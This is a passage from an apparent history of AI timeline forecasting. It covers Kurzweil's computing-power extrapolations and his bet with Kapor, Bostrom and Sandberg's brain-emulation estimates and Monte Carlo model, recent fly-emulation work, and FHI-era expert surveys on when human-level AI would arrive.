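C is the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys. The formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and eight months in the late 2040s. Kurzweil concluded from it that 1,000 dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of all human brains around 2049.

If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value, those dates would be about 2028 and 2068. Kurzweil's claim that growth is speeding up therefore hardly affects the forecast for a single brain, but it makes the forecast for all brains almost twenty years earlier. The evidence for that claim is a few changes of pace within one century.

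Kurzweil's broader statements are harder to check. He wrote that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Unlike calculations per dollar, progress has no agreed unit of measurement, and its rate depends on which inventions the historian counts.

### Estimating the brain

In 1999 and 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's power by counting signals:

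10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

This is similar to Sandberg's estimate for the cortex and is 200 times Moravec's figure for the whole brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil relied more on Moravec's approach of scaling up from one part of the brain. He started with Moravec's analysis of the retina but scaled by weight instead of volume, and again got about 10¹⁴.

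He added two other estimates. The engineer Lloyd Watts had written software that locates sounds about as well as people do, and estimated that this took 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions that do this in the brain contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which suggests about 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement, using 10⁸ calculations per second. At the same rate per neuron, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵. Kurzweil then chose 10¹⁶ as a cautious figure.

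Kurzweil thought the agreement between these estimates supported the approach, but they don't all measure the same thing. Watts reproduced what groups of neurons do together, while the Texas team simulated individual cells. All three estimates are also based on sensing and movement, not on the parts of the cortex that people use to plan or reason. For copying a particular person's mind, he used a much higher figure, 10¹⁹, because each signal between neurons might take a thousand calculations to simulate in detail.

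Kurzweil calculated that if his estimate of the brain was a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later.

From his price trend, Kurzweil estimated that 1,000 dollars would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. He moved the date to about 2020 for two reasons. Special-purpose chips could do repetitive calculations up to a thousand times more cheaply, and users could borrow the computers on the Internet, which were idle at least 99 per cent of the time. But the price trend already includes the full speed of every machine, whether or not its owner uses it, so borrowing can help one person but cannot raise the average amount of computing that 1,000 dollars buys.

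Kurzweil expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware, which puts its arrival at the end of the 2020s. His 2029 forecast therefore depends partly on a price trend and partly on his judgement of how fast scientists would come to understand the brain.

### From one brain to all of them

Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 concerns the world's total computing power. He assumed 10 billion people with brains that each perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 10²⁶ for all of humanity. He estimated that the world spent about 100 billion dollars a year on computing in 2005 and would spend a trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion times 1,000 dollars, so manufacturers would then add a billion times the computing power that 1,000 dollars buys each year.

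| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for 1,000 dollars | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending, in dollars | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Calculations per second added each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the Singularity because he expected a billionfold increase in the world's intelligence by then. He did not think the doubling he expected by the early 2030s would be a profound enough change.

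Judges can decide whether the 2029 forecast has come true, because it is about what one machine can do in a conversation. Nobody has proposed a test for the 2045 forecast, which is about the quantity of hardware and its effect on society. If a machine passed the Turing test on time but computer prices then stopped falling, only the first forecast would come true.

Kurzweil also used the word "singularity" differently from some earlier writers. He meant an enormous expansion of the whole civilisation's intelligence, including that of people who merge with machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used the word in 1993 for a runaway change caused mainly by machines with more than human intelligence, much like Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil agreed that a computer that reaches the human level will "necessarily soar past it", but he dated the Singularity sixteen years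 later.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument and finds no clear reason for the billionfold threshold. A billion might make sense as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should already have happened, but that does not explain why adding computing power equal to all human brains each year would fail to transform society. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compared the computing power added in one year with the total power of existing brains, when he should have counted all computers in use. This matters less, because computers last only a few years.

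Kurzweil's figures strengthen the objection to the threshold. Going from 10¹⁷ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes thirty doublings in thirteen years, or one every five months, which is faster than even the rate in his 2001 formula. He also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, which includes the gains from special chips and borrowed computers. Starting from there takes twenty doublings, or one every eight months, which matches the formula. But the higher figure would mean that manufacturers in the early 2030s were already adding a thousand times the power of all human brains every year. With a doubling every eight months, lowering the threshold from a billion times human brainpower to a million would move the Singularity to about 2038.

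### Would the software keep pace?

Kurzweil accepted that powerful hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", but he argued that progress in copying the brain's design in software was also speeding up exponentially. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and databases of scans and models were doubling in size at roughly the same rate. Researchers tended to build working models soon after the data became available. He expected that in the 2020s billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its activity from inside.

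The Texas simulation was one of his examples of a working model. It had more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 connections, and the researchers trained it to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye, as in a classic experiment on people and animals. After they adjusted its settings, it learned and unlearned the association much as living subjects do. When they removed parts of the network, the results resembled those from rabbits with damage to the same region.

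This was progress, but the cerebellum is unusually uniform, with the same basic wiring repeated billions of times. Kurzweil acknowledged that scientists had only preliminary models of two visual areas, had yet to explain thirty-six others, and understood the cortex less than any other part of the brain.

Kurzweil was also optimistic because he thought the brain's initial design should be no more complex than a large computer program. The human genome contains 800 million bytes of information, which he thought would compress to between 30 and 100 million, and only about half of that describes the brain. However, the size of a design limits only how much there is to discover, and even a short program can take people a very long time to understand.

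Critics thought Kurzweil had badly underestimated how long it would take to reverse engineer the brain. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie in *IEEE Spectrum*, reported objections from neuroscientists and AI researchers that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do it. A year later, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves developed the objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review*.

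Allen and Greaves argued that scientists run into a "complexity brake", needing more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they go into a natural system. Kling quotes the passage in *The Complexity Brake*. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, that brain science would need "a massive acceleration" to meet Kurzweil's date, and they saw no sign of one.

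Allen and Greaves also considered ways around this problem, which AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises. Engineers might copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, but they would still need to know how its parts behave to turn a scan into a working model. They might also build an intelligent machine from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought AI research was far from this and subject to the same brake.

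Kurzweil's equations show how much depends on this. He assumed that each unit of computing power adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries instead become harder, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, then with constant spending it grows only with the square of time, not exponentially. Computer prices had fallen exponentially for a century, which suggests that this effect was weak in that industry, but that is little evidence about neuroscience.

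In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book. Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and did not answer the arguments he had made since. The book does have an answer to one of their claims, that evolution has precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular purpose. The genome is far too small to specify each structure separately, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. That is a good reason to expect fewer separate discoveries than Allen and Greaves did, but it gives no estimate of how long each will take.

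Neither side had a way to measure progress in scientific understanding. Kurzweil's doubling times apply to instruments and quantities of data, and AI Impacts points out that he never compared the speed of software development with that of hardware or expressed it in years. It makes a similar complaint about Allen, whose description of slow progress cannot show that scientists will miss a particular date. Allen and Greaves found the weakest step in Kurzweil's argument but did not show that 2045 was too early.

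### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil made a public bet on his Turing test date with Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus. Kapor wagered that no machine would pass by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at 20,000 dollars, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

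Turing had left many details of his test open, so the two men published rules for their bet as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Each of them, or a substitute, sits on a three-member committee, and together they choose the third member. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, a total of 24 hours per trial. Candidates may invent their life stories.

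To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must also equal or exceed that of at least two of the foils. A computer indistinguishable from the people could still fail the ranking by chance. To keep the comparison fair, the foils must be people without implants, genetic enhancement or help from other computers.

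These rules are much stricter than the five-minute test in Turing's prediction. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have tried to claim victory, but he rejected the result in a statement that Integral Options (2014) reprinted. The bet's rules do, however, leave one important question to the committee, which is how expert the judges should be.

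In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a computer without a body, senses or feelings cannot have human experiences, and that a clever judge would expose it by asking about them. Kurzweil expected machines to learn a great deal by reading. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning they cannot fully put it into words and never write it down. He also thought scientists would eventually abandon the metaphor of the brain as a computer, as they had abandoned the metaphor of the brain as a telephone switchboard.

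In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) answered that the Turing test measures performance, so a machine needs only to behave as if it were self-aware. He expected machines to have real or virtual bodies, and brain research to explain emotion, which he considered the most complex thing people do. He called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling argument, but replied that machines would learn by dealing with people directly and by observing vast numbers of human interactions on the web.

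Kurzweil conceded that the machine would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to defend an invented life story while the human foils could use their own. He concluded that it would need to surpass human intelligence to pass. By that reasoning, he could lose the bet even if human-level AI existed by 2029.

Kapor's argument about consciousness is the weaker part of his case, since the judges see only text. Experiments could test his argument about tacit knowledge by measuring how much a machine can work out from text about things people never state directly. In 2002 nobody had trained a program on enough text to find out.

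## Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg: estimates from brain hardware and brain emulation

Kurzweil reduced several estimates of the brain's computing power to one cautious figure and forecast a single year. Nick Bostrom worked from similar estimates but kept the full range. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), written before he founded FHI, outlined "the case for believing" that machines would surpass people within the first third of the twenty-first century.

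Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. He expected it to follow soon after human-level AI, because even if nobody improved the software, an AI would think twice as fast each time processor speed doubled. Most of the paper therefore concerns when human-level hardware and software would arrive.

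### From 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second

Bostrom's upper figure assumes that a computer has to simulate every neuron separately, along with its synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

He rounded this to 10¹⁷. Bostrom took the lower figure, 10¹⁴, unchanged from Moravec, who had scaled it up from the retina. He explained the thousandfold difference by redundancy. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together to carry a signal above the background noise, so a program that reproduces only what the pool achieves needs far fewer operations. He thought the cortex was probably at least as redundant as the retina, because evolution had presumably optimised simple tasks like detecting edges more thoroughly than complex ones. Anders Sandberg, later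 his co-author, argued in the same year that the cortex might compute far more than the retina.

Bostrom also noted that the first human-level AI might need hardware closer to the upper figure. The lower figure depends on replacing a thousand neurons with an efficient program. To do that, researchers must know what those neurons do together, and they might learn this only by building a whole artificial brain first.

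The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure, 10¹⁴, between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The earlier year in each pair assumes that speed doubles every 12 months, and the later year assumes every 18 months. Moravec's date for 10¹⁴ was some twenty years later because he was forecasting when a 1,000-dollar machine would reach that speed. Bostrom allowed up to another decade before AI researchers could use such supercomputers. He also doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, but his dates for the upper figure assume that the trend continues past then.

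Bostrom offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years for the software, or 2012. He thought neuroscientists might by then know enough about how the brain learns to put the same principles into a computer. His main evidence was that the cortex seems to start out fairly uniform and to specialise through experience. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom inferred that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. The experiments do make a common learning method more likely, but they are little help in estimating how long it would take to find one. Bostrom based his timing on the recent progress of computational neuroscience, which had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, and on tools then under development, such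 as better brain scanners and large arrays of recording electrodes.

The original paper gives no probability. Bostrom added one in the last of four postscripts, in March 2008, putting the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent, so he was less confident than his abstract had sounded. He explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that one could also make a case against.

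In an earlier postscript, from October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and so passed Moravec's figure on schedule, although AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. He also noted that the Blue Brain project in Switzerland had begun to simulate a small piece of cortex in fine biological detail. Simulating a whole brain in that detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, whereas Bostrom had written in 1998 that the true requirement could not be much higher than 10¹⁷. The computing power required evidently depended on how closely the computer had to copy the brain.

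### The 2008 roadmap

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) argued that human-level AI "might well" appear within fifty years and described two routes to it. One was to work out the brain's methods and reuse them. The other was to copy a brain by taking it apart while frozen, recording every neuron and synapse, and running the result on a computer, which "would not require any insight into higher-level human cognition". He admitted that this second route sounded more like science fiction than the first.

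FHI held a two-day workshop on the second route in Oxford in May 2007, with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the report that followed, divides the work into three parts. First, technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. Software would then trace the neurons through the images, find the synapses and estimate the properties of each. Finally, a large computer would run the model, connected to a simulated body. To count as an emulation, the model must reproduce the brain's internal workings at some level of detail, as well as its outward behaviour.

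They distinguished eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. For most levels they estimated the number of parts, the calculations per part and the updates per second, then worked out when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run one human brain in real time. The table gives the central levels. Each level includes everything in the one above it.

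| Level | What the computer keeps track of | Operations per second | Enough memory | Enough speed, supercomputer trend | Enough speed, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within neurons | 10²² | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
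| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 2034 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2038 | 2052 | 2100 |

The two speed columns differ because price-performance had been rising tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. A project with a billion dollars instead of a million could start 11 years earlier on the first trend and 19 years earlier on the second. The figure for level 4 looks ten times too low, since 10¹⁵ connections updated a thousand times a second, at ten operations per update, would need 10¹⁹ operations a second. Correcting it would delay the forecast for that level by four to six years.

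In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. Across that range, the computing power required differs ten-millionfold, or by 23 doublings, and the estimated dates run from 2019 to 2087. Moravec and Kurzweil could treat errors in their estimates of the brain as minor, but here a difference of even one level can move the date by a quarter of a century.

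Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, "full human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century", with emulations of small mammals one or two decades earlier. A powerful enough computer would cost a million dollars by 2033 on the supercomputer trend, or a billion dollars by 2049 on the slower trend. Both dates are for the computer alone, and Sandberg and Bostrom gave no probability for their conclusion.

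### Copying and understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain emulation depended mostly on work whose duration could be estimated, rather than on insights that might take a week or a lifetime. It had a well-defined goal, and engineers could measure how far their microscopes and computers fell short of it. In AI, they wrote, nobody had "any clear metric of how far we are from success".

Their argument depends on the claim that emulation requires little understanding of the brain as a whole. Researchers would need a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. An emulation with the right parts and rules would behave as the brain does, even if researchers did not know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is or how intelligence arises from it.

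But researchers must discover the rules before they can copy anything. An electron microscope shows a synapse's shape but much less of its chemistry, so researchers have to learn to infer its strength from its appearance. They must also find the level of detail below which nothing affects the brain's behaviour. Such a level exists for a laser, whose output engineers can predict without following each atom, but not for a turbulent fluid. If the brain has none, emulation is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged both problems. They also observed that extra money buys microscopes and computers more readily than neuroscientific understanding, and that the tasks specific to emulation were the hardest to forecast because few people worked on them.

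The argument also leaves out whether anyone will pay for the work. In a 2012 paper on Open Philanthropy's website, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala classed the emulation forecast as a "plan", meaning a prediction that a project will succeed if somebody decides to do it. Such a prediction can be correct even if the project never starts.

An analysis by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives a reason to doubt that emulation is easier to forecast. It suggests that, over long periods, forecasters can predict what machines will be able to do more easily than which technical solution will achieve it, because economic incentives reward the ability, whichever solution provides it. Emulation is one such solution, and if another kind of AI reaches human level first, much of the commercial reason for emulating a brain disappears. A sound date for emulation would therefore give at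 best a latest date for human-level AI.

### Sandberg's simulation of the date

Sandberg later tried to include the uncertain science in the forecast. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), he drew each unknown quantity at random from a range of plausible values and calculated the result. He repeated this to generate 100,000 imaginary futures and see how the results were distributed.

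In each one, the model picks a level of detail, usually close to level 5, and a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. It then picks a curve for future computing power per dollar that fits past data but eventually levels off. Serious work on scanning a whole brain begins within 30 years and succeeds about ten years later, give or take ten. The neuroscience begins at the same time, but the time it takes varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives once the computer, scanner and neuroscience are all ready.

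The median date for emulation is 2064 among the futures in which it arrives. A quarter of the dates fall before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4 per cent fall before 2040. Computers never become powerful enough in 20 per cent of all futures, so the model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of computing data, and with a curve that never levels off.

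| Computing data and curve | First quarter arrive by | Median | Three quarters arrive by | Computers never powerful enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, levelling off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Main data, steady exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | 0% |

The older data give an earlier median but a lower overall chance of emulation, only about 37 per cent even by 2074, because in many futures it never arrives. In the last row, removing the limit on computing power delays emulation by half a century, because a steady exponential follows the slow average growth of the whole historical record, while the other curves pick up the faster growth after 2000. The choice of curve thus matters more than the width of the distribution in any single version.

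Neuroscience was the last requirement to be met in 35 per cent of the main version's futures, and Sandberg had the least evidence for that input. He doubted that anyone could estimate how long it would take to turn scans into working models. A forecaster would want to compare the problem with similar past problems, but he wrote that "the reference class will become apparent too late to be useful". He described the inputs as "the author's own guesses" and recommended treating the predictions with great caution. The model's advantage is that critics can change any of the guesses and see how the predicted date changes.

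### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Brain scanning has advanced a long way in small animals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found complete wiring diagrams of adult nervous systems only for a millimetre-long worm and the fruit fly. In mice and humans, the largest volumes mapped this fully were about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of a human brain. The cost of reconstructing a neuron had fallen from about 16,500 dollars for the first worm to about 100 dollars in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At 100 dollars each, the 10¹¹ neurons in Bostrom's calculation would cost 10 trillion dollars to reconstruct, and Sandberg's model put no limit on the scanning budget.

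Sandberg left memory out of his model because he thought computers would have enough memory many years before they had enough processing speed. By 2025, however, the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain were memory and the speed of the connections between chips, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A single top graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a simple model of a mouse brain, but the model would need several times the chip's memory. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a basic test model on the scale of a human brain ran on about 14,000 such processors, 120 times slower than real time.

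Researchers still don't know how to deduce what neurons do from how they look, the step to which the copying argument gave the least attention. Recordings from living brains could supply the missing information, but Schons thinks researchers may not be able to record every neuron in a mouse brain until late this century, if ever.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. They wanted the emulation to be able to learn, and proposed training an animal before scanning it to see whether the copy remembered the training. No fly model has met that standard. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulation of 139,255 fly neurons that walks and grooms in a virtual body, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that it cannot form memories. The release of a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system later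 that year inspired videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not run the full path from the senses to movement, and he concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

Lifelike movement is poor evidence of emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how a University of Washington team connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one.

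## The Future of Humanity Institute's polls of 2011 to 2013

While FHI's researchers were estimating when engineers could copy a brain, they also began asking other people when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom ran a short poll at a conference in 2011. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups, and Bostrom used the results in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

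### Earlier polls

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, list earlier polls to compare with their own. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists to choose between five time periods for the arrival of human-level AI, and their median forecast was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that this is longer than in almost all later surveys, whose medians were 30 to 40 years away. But the options were coarse, so anyone who expected 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predictions and could only record samples of opinion.

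In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the summer workshop that launched the field. Its organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and 41 per cent chose "never". The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Only 21 per cent of the 89 people who answered chose "never", so either the wording or the change in who answered made a large difference.

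Three years later Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad abilities like a person's. All but four did AI research. Their median forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance that a machine would solve problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality science by 2045. They disagreed about the order of these milestones. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes one who thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test must also hide the ways in which it is superior to people. Kurzweil had made much the same point about his bet with Kapor.

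### The Winter Intelligence poll of 2011

Sandberg and Bostrom handed out their questionnaire in January 2011 at FHI's Winter Intelligence conference and got 35 back, a response rate of about 41 per cent. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This is a high standard for intellectual work, but it does not require physical skills. They asked by what years the chance of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent if no global catastrophe halted progress.

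| Chance of human-level machine intelligence | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50 per cent | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90 per cent | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The middle half of the answers, between the first and third quartiles, spanned forty years for the 50 per cent dates and a century and a half for the 90 per cent dates. Two people thought that human-level machine intelligence was impossible, and three thought the chance of it ever being developed was between 50 and 90 per cent. The dates in the table come from the other 30.

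Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". The sample was small, the questionnaire was simple, and some people had come in groups whose members presumably thought alike. Only eight respondents worked in AI or robotics, although respondents overall rated the subject, on average, as close to a minor research focus of their own. They had also selected themselves by attending, and AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014) notes that a conference on the effects of AI appeals most to people who expect those effects soon.

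The group was more cautious than the one at AGI-09, whose median dates for passing the Turing test were ten years earlier at 50 per cent probability and 75 years earlier at 90 per cent. Sandberg still thought the polls broadly agreed, and in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) he suggested that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". If so, agreement between polls is weak evidence that the dates are right, because respondents may be repeating a shared assumption.

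One question was whether IBM's computer Watson would beat the best human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5 per cent chance of winning, and it won. The respondents had thought hard about AI, but they were only mildly confident about a contest a month away. A single event cannot show whether a group's probabilities are accurate.

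### Milestones five years before human-level AI

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked whether respondents could think of a milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Nine of the 24 answers named an animal. Some described an emulation of a dog's or monkey's brain, and others a machine as intelligent as a mouse, a rat or an ape. Two people chose a machine with the abilities of a toddler, and another chose one equivalent to a child of seven or eight.

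Other respondents would look for intellectual achievements. One named victory in an Oxford Union-style debate, and another named an AI writing the world's best chess program. Others suggested AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones, or an AI that could do AI research at the human level. One respondent thought AI had already reached the milestone, and two could not name any.

These answers hint at the respondents' reasoning, which the dates alone do not. Anyone who expects to get from a mouse-level machine to a human-level one in five years must think that the basic design of a mammal's brain is the hard part and that enlarging it is comparatively easy. Anyone who names an AI that does AI research probably expects it to speed up the remaining work, as Good did. Two such people could give the same date but react quite differently to the same news. Asked how closely the first human-level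 machine would resemble a brain, eight people chose brain emulation, twelve a design inspired by biology and twelve something completely artificial.

### High-level machine intelligence

Müller and Bostrom wanted a term that would not annoy respondents or influence their answers. They thought "human-level intelligence" was elusive and provoked resistance, and that readers would associate terms like "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" with particular groups and opinions. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Sandberg and Bostrom had used the same initials in 2011 for "human-level machine intelligence", so the meaning of HLMI depends on the survey.

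HLMI is a lower standard than the 2011 definition in that a machine could fail at nearly half of all professions and still qualify, but a higher one in that many professions involve physical work. The HLMI definition leaves out cost. The AI Impacts surveys that began in 2016 kept the name but defined it as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most". It could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do, and these could give quite different dates because a few occupations, such as shop work and driving, employ a great many people. Respondents raised further problems in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, published on the survey's website. One asked whether a collection of separate programs, each built for a single profession, would count. If it did, machines might already have reached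 the target, depending on how one divided work into professions. Mark Bishop made the related point that a respondent might expect machines to master several narrowly specified professions by some date without expecting them to master most professions at once.

Before asking when HLMI would arrive, Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a list of research approaches and asked which might contribute most to it. They hoped this would make people think about what HLMI requires. Cognitive science came first with 48 per cent. Artificial neural networks got 40 per cent, faster hardware 37 per cent and large datasets 36 per cent. Whole brain emulation was the choice of 46 per cent of respondents from the AGI conferences but none of the most-cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, which makes it doubtful that many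 based their dates on a particular route to HLMI.

### Four groups and their dates

The largest group of respondents had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom organised one and hosted the other. Most attendees did technical work and believed the field should return to the goal of general intelligence.

Another group came from the 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, which Müller had also organised. Most of the group were theorists, and many doubted that progress would be easy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since its early years, was one of the conference's keynote speakers.

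The two remaining groups had no such connection with the survey. One consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only researchers who have published in the field. For the other, Müller and Bostrom used Microsoft's academic search engine to find the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were mostly senior technical researchers, many of them American.

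| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
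| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The dates are medians, and they assume that science continues without major disruption. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, commented that "unknown unknowns" mattered most to the date. He compared HLMI with the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved that any such system must be incomplete. Kuipers meant that an unforeseen barrier can appear, not that Gödel's theorem rules out AI. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer said he found it extremely hard to give an answer that went beyond "mere guessing".

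### Is the answer 2040 or 2050?

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom put the 50 per cent date "around 2040-2050", which fairly describes the four groups. According to Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), Bostrom's book gave pooled dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075. The middle date, 2040, is much less representative than the range because it is the AGI group's median, and the other three medians are 2048, 2050 and 2050. The pooled figure probably matches the lowest group median because many people chose the round number 2040. Sandberg and Bostrom had noticed in 2011 that respondents tended to answer in whole decades.

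Pooling the responses weights each group by how many of its members replied. The two groups from Müller and Bostrom's own conferences supplied 115 of the 170 responses, or 68 per cent, and the AGI group alone supplied 42 per cent. The most-cited authors supplied 17 per cent. Averaging the four medians, which counts each group equally, gives 2047. There is no strong reason to prefer either weighting.

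People working on AGI may expect HLMI earlier because optimists are more likely to enter the field, or because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives both reasons, but also notes that these researchers work on the problems closest to human-level AI and so may know most about it. The survey results are consistent with either view. The gap between groups is only about ten years, whereas the middle half of a single group's estimates in 2011 spanned forty years.

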